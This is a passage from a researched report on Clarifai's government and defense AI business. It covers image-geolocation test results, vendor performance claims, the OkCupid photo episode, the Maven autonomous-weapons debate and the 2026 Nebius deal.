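Michael Gormish, the lead researcher on both NGA projects, later co-wrote a paper on the same problem. *Enhancing Worldwide Image Geolocation by Ensembling Satellite-Based Ground-Level Attribute Predictors* (Bianco, Eigen and Gormish, 2025) even uses the term "region reduction classifiers". The paper does not mention NGA funding, and the tests used public photographs, so the results do not evaluate what NGA received. The results are still the best available evidence on how well this kind of system works.

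The researchers started with two geolocation models from outside the company, GeoEstimation and GeoCLIP, which score each part of the world by how likely it is that the photograph was taken there. The researchers then trained two classifiers, one to estimate local population density from a photograph and the other to recognize land cover. Satellite-based maps show where each density and land cover type occurs, so each classifier's output can also become a map of scores. Multiplying the maps gives a high score only to places that fit all the evidence.

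Most earlier studies measured the distance between a model's single best guess and the true location. That is of limited use to an analyst who intends to search several candidate areas. Bianco and colleagues instead ranked all areas by score and asked how often the true location fell within the top-ranked areas, up to a fixed total size:

recall(A) = photographs whose true location is within the top-ranked A square kilometers ÷ all photographs

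The table gives recall for GeoCLIP, the stronger of the two existing models, with and without the population classifier. Im2GPS3k is a standard set of test photographs. The researchers rebalanced both sets to contain equal numbers of photographs from each of four population density levels.

| Area searched (square km) | Im2GPS3k, GeoCLIP alone | Im2GPS3k, with population | Street View, GeoCLIP alone | Street View, with population |
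|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 41.2% | 41.0% | 13.3% | 16.6% |
| 130,000 | 68.3% | 71.0% | 44.7% | 54.4% |
| 1.8 million | 88.4% | 90.6% | 77.5% | 83.4% |
| 20 million | 97.4% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 94.6% |

The population classifier helped most on Google Street View pictures. With a search area of 130,000 square kilometers, about the size of England, it raised recall from 44.7 to 54.4 percent, a useful gain that still left out the true location for almost half the photographs. At 2,000 square kilometers, which an analyst could search much more easily, the combined system missed the true location for about five in six.

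GeoCLIP also did far worse on Street View than on Im2GPS3k. The look of the pictures is a more likely cause than rural scenery alone, since both sets had the same mix of population densities. Street View pictures show more roadside scenery than the Flickr photographs used to train the model, and the researchers had angled the view 15 degrees downward. Intelligence photographs probably differ from Flickr pictures too, so the Street View results may better predict performance in the field.

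Adding more evidence did not always help. On Im2GPS3k, using both the population and land-cover classifiers cut recall at 2,000 square kilometers from 41.2 to 37.5 percent. The multiplication step may partly explain the drop, because one classifier's mistake can push the correct location far down the ranking.

### Claims about speed and an outside test

Clarifai publishes figures for its video software, but they are hard to interpret. Its web page *Full Motion Video Analysis* claims a sixfold reduction in manual search time. Another page, *AI for Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance (ISR)*, claims that automation makes video review 100 times faster. An hour of work would take ten minutes at the first rate and 36 seconds at the second. The two figures may refer to different tasks, but Clarifai does not explain how it measured either, or how many objects the faster process missed.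 It also claims a 24-fold "improvement" in video face recognition without specifying whether that means speed or accuracy.

One outside test of a commercial Clarifai model is relevant to the company's earlier work on an offensive-image filter for Maven. *A deep-learning approach to early identification of suggested sexual harassment from videos* (2023) tested Clarifai's content-moderation model on film clips, frame by frame. The model failed to recognize gore in most of the scenes where blood was clearly visible on a victim. The paper also found that Clarifai's documentation did not clearly define the model's categories, which makes it difficult to tell what counts as an error. The Maven filter may have used a different model, and results on film clips are weak evidence of how well Clarifai's software finds vehicles in drone footage.

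## The government product, the case made for it and the 2026 Nebius deal

Clarifai sold agencies a general-purpose platform for building and running AI models, and each agency had to adapt the platform to its own work. It covered every step from labeling images to running a finished model on a small device in the field or on a classified network.

### What an agency could buy

In its government brochure, Clarifai divides the platform into named products:

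| Product | What it does |
|---|---|
| Scribe | Labels data with a model's help; Clarifai's own human labelers can also do the work |
| Spacetime | Searches stored data by keyword or similarity |
| Enlight | Trains models and evaluates them |
| Armada | Runs models, adding or removing computing power as demand changes |
| Mesh | Links models and rules together in a drag-and-drop editor |
| Collectors | Gathers examples from a model in use, to help train the next version |
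| Flare | Runs models on low-power devices or on-site machines |
| AI Lake | Keeps models, datasets and workflows in one place and controls who can use them |

Many of these tools need little or no programming. In a sponsored article for the trade site Intelligence Community News, Clarifai argued that there were too few data scientists to meet the demand for AI, so ordinary service members should be able to build models. They would use transfer learning, which means taking a model already trained on millions of examples and adjusting it with a much smaller new set. An analyst looking for one type of missile launcher, for example, would need pictures of that launcher but would not have to teach the model what a vehicle looks like.

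Clarifai also claimed that this makes AI easier to explain, because users can see the data used to customize the model. The added pictures provide only a small part of an explanation. The analyst probably can't see the millions of pictures used to train the original model, and neither set would show why the software mistook a particular fuel truck for a launcher.

Agencies could also use ready-made models instead of training their own. On its government web page, Clarifai offers facial recognition, translation, summarization and filters for offensive text and images, as well as help adapting large language models.

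Clarifai built some of its face models from photographs that it should never have received. In 2014 Zeiler asked the dating site OkCupid, whose founders had invested in Clarifai, for access to its data. OkCupid gave Clarifai nearly three million users' photographs without telling the users, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated after the New York Times reported on the photographs in 2019. According to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026), the FTC's proposed settlement of March 30, 2026, would bar OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group from misrepresenting how they collect and disclose personal data.

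The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. In April Clarifai said it had deleted the photographs and any models trained on them, and that it had not shared the data with third parties. The Next Web mentions Clarifai's military contracts but does not connect the face models with any of them. Clarifai's statement about sharing covers the photographs but not the models, so customers may have used the models.

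The newest part of the government product was compute orchestration, software that decides which computer runs which model. When Clarifai announced its Air Force video contract in April 2025, it said the software could run models on edge devices, on an agency's own servers and on isolated networks such as SIPR and JWICS. The software can split one graphics chip among several models and group requests so that the chip is idle less often. This is especially useful on a classified network, where an agency cannot rent more machines from an ordinary public cloud when demand rises.

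Clarifai claims in the brochure that Scribe makes labeling 100 times faster. At that rate, labeling an hour of video would take three hours instead of 300. To review every frame in that time, a person would have to check ten per second, so the claim can hold for video only if the software labels most frames without review. Clarifai also advertises savings of "as much as 70%" on running models, without saying what it compared against. It advertises 99.99 percent uptime, or less than an hour of downtime a year, but on an isolated network, uptime would depend heavily on the agency's own hardware.

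### The promise of "zero hallucinations"

Clarifai also tells agencies that they can build a chatbot that answers questions about their own documents "with zero hallucinations". A hallucination is a false statement that a language model makes up and presents as fact. Clarifai uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches the agency's files for documents that probably contain the answer, and a language model then writes a reply based on them.

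RAG can reduce hallucinations because it gives the model relevant text to work from, but it can't eliminate them. The search may find the wrong documents, or the files may not contain the answer, and the model may reply anyway. Even with the right documents, the model may treat two people who share a name as one person, or turn "may have left the base" into "left the base". Clarifai's description refers to documents that are "likely to contain the answers", which leaves room for the search to find the wrong ones.

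Clarifai gives no error rate or test result to support the promise, so an agency would have no reason to rely on it. Analysts would still need to check each answer against the source documents, so the chatbot would save them less time.

### From saving lives to "decision advantage"

When Zeiler defended Project Maven in June 2018, he wrote that Clarifai's goal was to save the lives of soldiers and civilians. Clarifai also pointed to civilian uses of the same technology, such as disaster response and search and rescue. Later that year Sean Alger, who ran the new government subsidiary, talked to Bloomberg at length about disaster survivors, missing children and climate change, but was vague about military uses.

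Zeiler told Bloomberg that he had always seen Maven as a tryout with the Pentagon and that government work could grow faster than commercial sales. Alger said his own chances would improve if Google wanted to leave the market.

In 2021 Clarifai recruited four people with long government careers to a new advisory council. In February Clarifai (2021) announced the first, Robert Ashley, a retired lieutenant general who had directed the Defense Intelligence Agency. He had earlier headed intelligence at JSOC, the special operations command that Clarifai lists as a customer. In April Clarifai (2021) added Barbara Fast, a retired major general. She had been director of intelligence for the multinational force in Iraq and then led federal defense businesses at companies including Boeing.

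In May, Clarifai (2021) announced the appointment of Jacqueline Tame, former acting deputy director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. She had also advised the under secretary of defense for intelligence, whose office started Maven. Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's former head of acquisition, followed in June, according to Clarifai's *Ellen M. Lord, Former Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment* (2021).

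These advisers knew how military and intelligence agencies choose and buy technology, which is valuable to a small supplier. Their published praise is weak evidence of the software's quality. Fast, Tame and Lord all used the same words to say they looked forward to helping agencies "enhance intelligence, scale operations efficiently and reduce risks", so Clarifai probably drafted the quotations. The company did not disclose what it paid the advisers, and it did not credit any of them with winning a contract.

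The announcements also put military uses first. Each lists what Clarifai's software can do for government, starting with "recognizing and tracking threats" and mentioning disaster victims near the end. Fast spoke of "winning the global technology arms race". In the same release, Clarifai said it had partnered with Palantir to supply algorithms for the Army's Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN), a ground station program.

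The last item on the list changed twice. It was security at "borders and airports" in February and April, "points of entry" in May, and "U.S. government facilities" in June. Clarifai did not explain its changes, which may be no more than editing.

In the sponsored article, Clarifai warned that the United States could fall behind China unless its forces adopted AI faster. It promised commanders "decision advantage", a military term for understanding a situation and acting on it sooner than an opponent can. It also claimed its technology was in use "across numerous active mission-critical military deployments" but named none of them.

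By October 2024, Clarifai was using Maven as a selling point. Zeiler had written in 2018 that the company normally did not comment on specific clients, but when Clarifai announced its partnership with the data company Crimson Phoenix, it listed several military and intelligence customers and called Maven "the first large-scale AI program for the government". Clarifai said the partnership would help customers identify targets of interest and "distinguish enemy soldiers from civilians". Zeiler said the work would turn data into "plans of decisive action that support the warfighter and the supply chain".

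Telling soldiers from civilians fits Zeiler's original argument, since a commander who can reliably tell them apart should kill fewer civilians. It is also much harder than finding a truck. A camera can pick up a uniform or a rifle, but some fighters wear ordinary clothes and some civilians carry guns. Whether someone is a lawful target can also depend on what they are doing as well as how they look. Clarifai did not explain how its software would make the distinction or report any test of it.

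In the April 2025 Air Force announcement, Clarifai stressed relief for overloaded analysts and faster decisions, and did not mention targets or civilians.

### Autonomous weapons and the employees' consent

Liz O'Sullivan wrote to Zeiler in January 2019 on behalf of a group of employees, according to Fortune's *At Amazon, Google and more, big tech employees are speaking out* (2019). Cade Metz quoted more of the letter in a New York Times article that Low (2019) reposted in *Is Ethical Artificial Intelligence Even Possible?* The employees warned that hackers could compromise the technology and that bias was unavoidable. They wanted Clarifai to define its ethics publicly, so that people could trust it to build the technology without outside control. They did not ask for regulation, which they thought would slow progress.

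Part of the dispute was about consent. Clarifai said in 2018 that it had moved two employees off the Maven team when they no longer wanted to take part. O'Sullivan argued in her essay for the ACLU that employees had no way to know whether Maven would only count objects, as the Pentagon said, or become a targeting system for autonomous drones. A transfer helps someone who objects to a known project, but not someone whose work on an ordinary object detector later ends up in a weapon.

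This concern has partly come true. The Pentagon said in 2019 that nobody had used the AI from companies such as Google and Clarifai for offensive purposes. By 2026, officers were choosing targets with the Maven Smart System. People still make those choices, so this isn't the autonomous killing O'Sullivan feared. It is not publicly known whether any of Clarifai's models contributed.

Zeiler mainly replied that better technology would make weapons more accurate and so reduce civilian deaths and friendly fire. He expected even autonomous weapons to be more accurate than weapons under human control. He also told NPR that the target would often be a weapons cache or a bridge with nobody nearby, and that countries like China were already building such weapons.

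O'Sullivan gave several reasons to doubt that autonomous weapons would save lives. Recognition software makes mistakes, and often makes more for people with darker skin. It may correctly identify a person with a gun but fail to detect that someone forced that person to carry it. An enemy could hack the weapon, and even its programmers might be unable to explain why it killed someone. She also argued that governments would find it easier to use force if their own soldiers were not at risk.

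The two sides were partly talking about different kinds of accuracy. A guided missile can hit exactly where it was aimed and still kill the wrong people if the software misidentified them. Zeiler's argument holds only if the software is better than people at both identifying targets and aiming, and he offered no data on that.

His argument also depends on the number of strikes. If AI halved the civilian deaths per strike but led commanders to order three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by 50%. O'Sullivan had no data on this either, but her point about the lower cost of using force means accuracy alone can't settle the question.

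O'Sullivan's answer on China was an international ban like those on chemical and biological weapons. The strongest point in Zeiler's favor is that a ban would be of little use if major powers ignored it. But Zeiler's reasoning would justify copying almost any weapon a rival builds, including the kinds that countries have agreed to give up.

Their accounts of what Zeiler told the staff also differ. O'Sullivan wrote that Zeiler was "totally willing" to sell autonomous weapons technology to the government. In the Times article and to NPR, Zeiler only predicted that the technology would be used in autonomous weapons. A supplier can predict this without offering to build a weapon, though Zeiler did not promise to prevent it.

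Zeiler had a separate answer for people who were uneasy about government work in general. He asked Bloomberg whether a parent whose child had been taken from a grocery store would want the best technology or tools from the 1970s. This is a good argument for letting the police use image recognition to find missing children. It has little bearing on drones, and an employee could consistently support the police use and refuse to work on drones.

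### Ethics review and limits on use

In 2018 Zeiler promised that Clarifai would "continually evaluate our role in all projects", and he told Bloomberg that the company had spent months developing an ethics department. He also announced a management position to ensure that every project was ethically sound, but it never materialized, according to the Times article that Low reposted. In early 2019 Zeiler told employees that internal ethics officers did not suit such a small company. O'Sullivan, his original choice as ethics adviser, left days later.

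Clarifai's announcements about its advisers, Crimson Phoenix and the 2025 Air Force contract do not mention an ethics review or a rule on human control. Its terms of service forbid customers, among other things, to reverse engineer the software, scrape data from it or use it to build large models that compete with Clarifai's own. These three rules protect the company's business and do not concern weapons.

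O'Sullivan wrote that Pentagon policy required a "human in the loop" for every decision to kill, with a loophole. The policy wording NPR quoted in 2019 is looser. It requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not necessarily mean a person approves each strike.

### What Nebius took and what it left

On May 12, 2026, Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, announced that Zeiler and Clarifai's core engineers and researchers were joining it (Nebius, 2026). Zeiler became senior vice president of research. Nebius agreed to buy Clarifai's patents on compute orchestration and inference (running trained models). It also received a permanent, non-exclusive license to Clarifai's newer inference software.

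Nebius wanted the technology for Token Factory, its service for running AI models for customers. The companies did not disclose the price. SiliconANGLE's *Nebius snaps up Clarifai's compute orchestration tech and talent* (2026) called the deal an "acqui-hire", a deal made largely to get another company's staff.

The license excludes Clarifai's "legacy computer vision models", the kind of technology behind most of its known defense work. It also excludes all intellectual property, products, services and commercial arrangements associated with US government and defense programs. Clarifai's *The Next Chapter* (2026) lists the Clarifai brand as another exclusion and confirms that some employees would not move to Nebius. Neither company gave a reason for excluding the government work.

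Clarifai therefore kept its government contracts and vision models but lost its founder and core technical team. This is a particular problem for its orchestration software, which it was promoting for classified networks only a year earlier. Since the license is non-exclusive, Clarifai can probably keep supplying its own copy of the software. But Nebius now controls the patents, so Clarifai may need permission to keep using the patented inventions. Neither company mentioned such an arrangement. Software on an isolated network also needs regular fixes, and many of the people best able to write them have left.

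The Air Force awarded Clarifai its latest imagery contract only about two months before the announcement, and most of the work remained. The project is small enough for a few people to finish if the right ones stayed.

Clarifai's commercial service may have closed. In *Top Clarifai Alternatives in 2026*, Zuzana Raidová (2026), head of marketing at the competitor Ximilar, wrote that Clarifai had stopped accepting new customers on May 19 and would end all its services on July 17. She was trying to win over Clarifai's customers, and she wrongly said that Nebius was acquiring Clarifai's whole portfolio. Clarifai's own post about the deal does not mention a shutdown. The specific dates make her account plausible, but it needs confirmation.

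A shutdown would not necessarily affect government customers, who were already working outside Clarifai's infrastructure in 2018. But it would leave the government business without commercial sales to help pay for development. It would also weaken part of Zeiler's original defense of Maven, that the military used the same technology any developer could buy.

It is unclear who now runs the business. Clarifai hired Jonathan Padgett to lead public-sector sales after he oversaw more than $20 million in government sales at the software company UiPath (Clarifai, 2023). He spoke for Clarifai when it announced the Air Force video contract in 2025 and may still be there, but neither company's announcement of the Nebius deal names a successor to Zeiler or a head of the government business.
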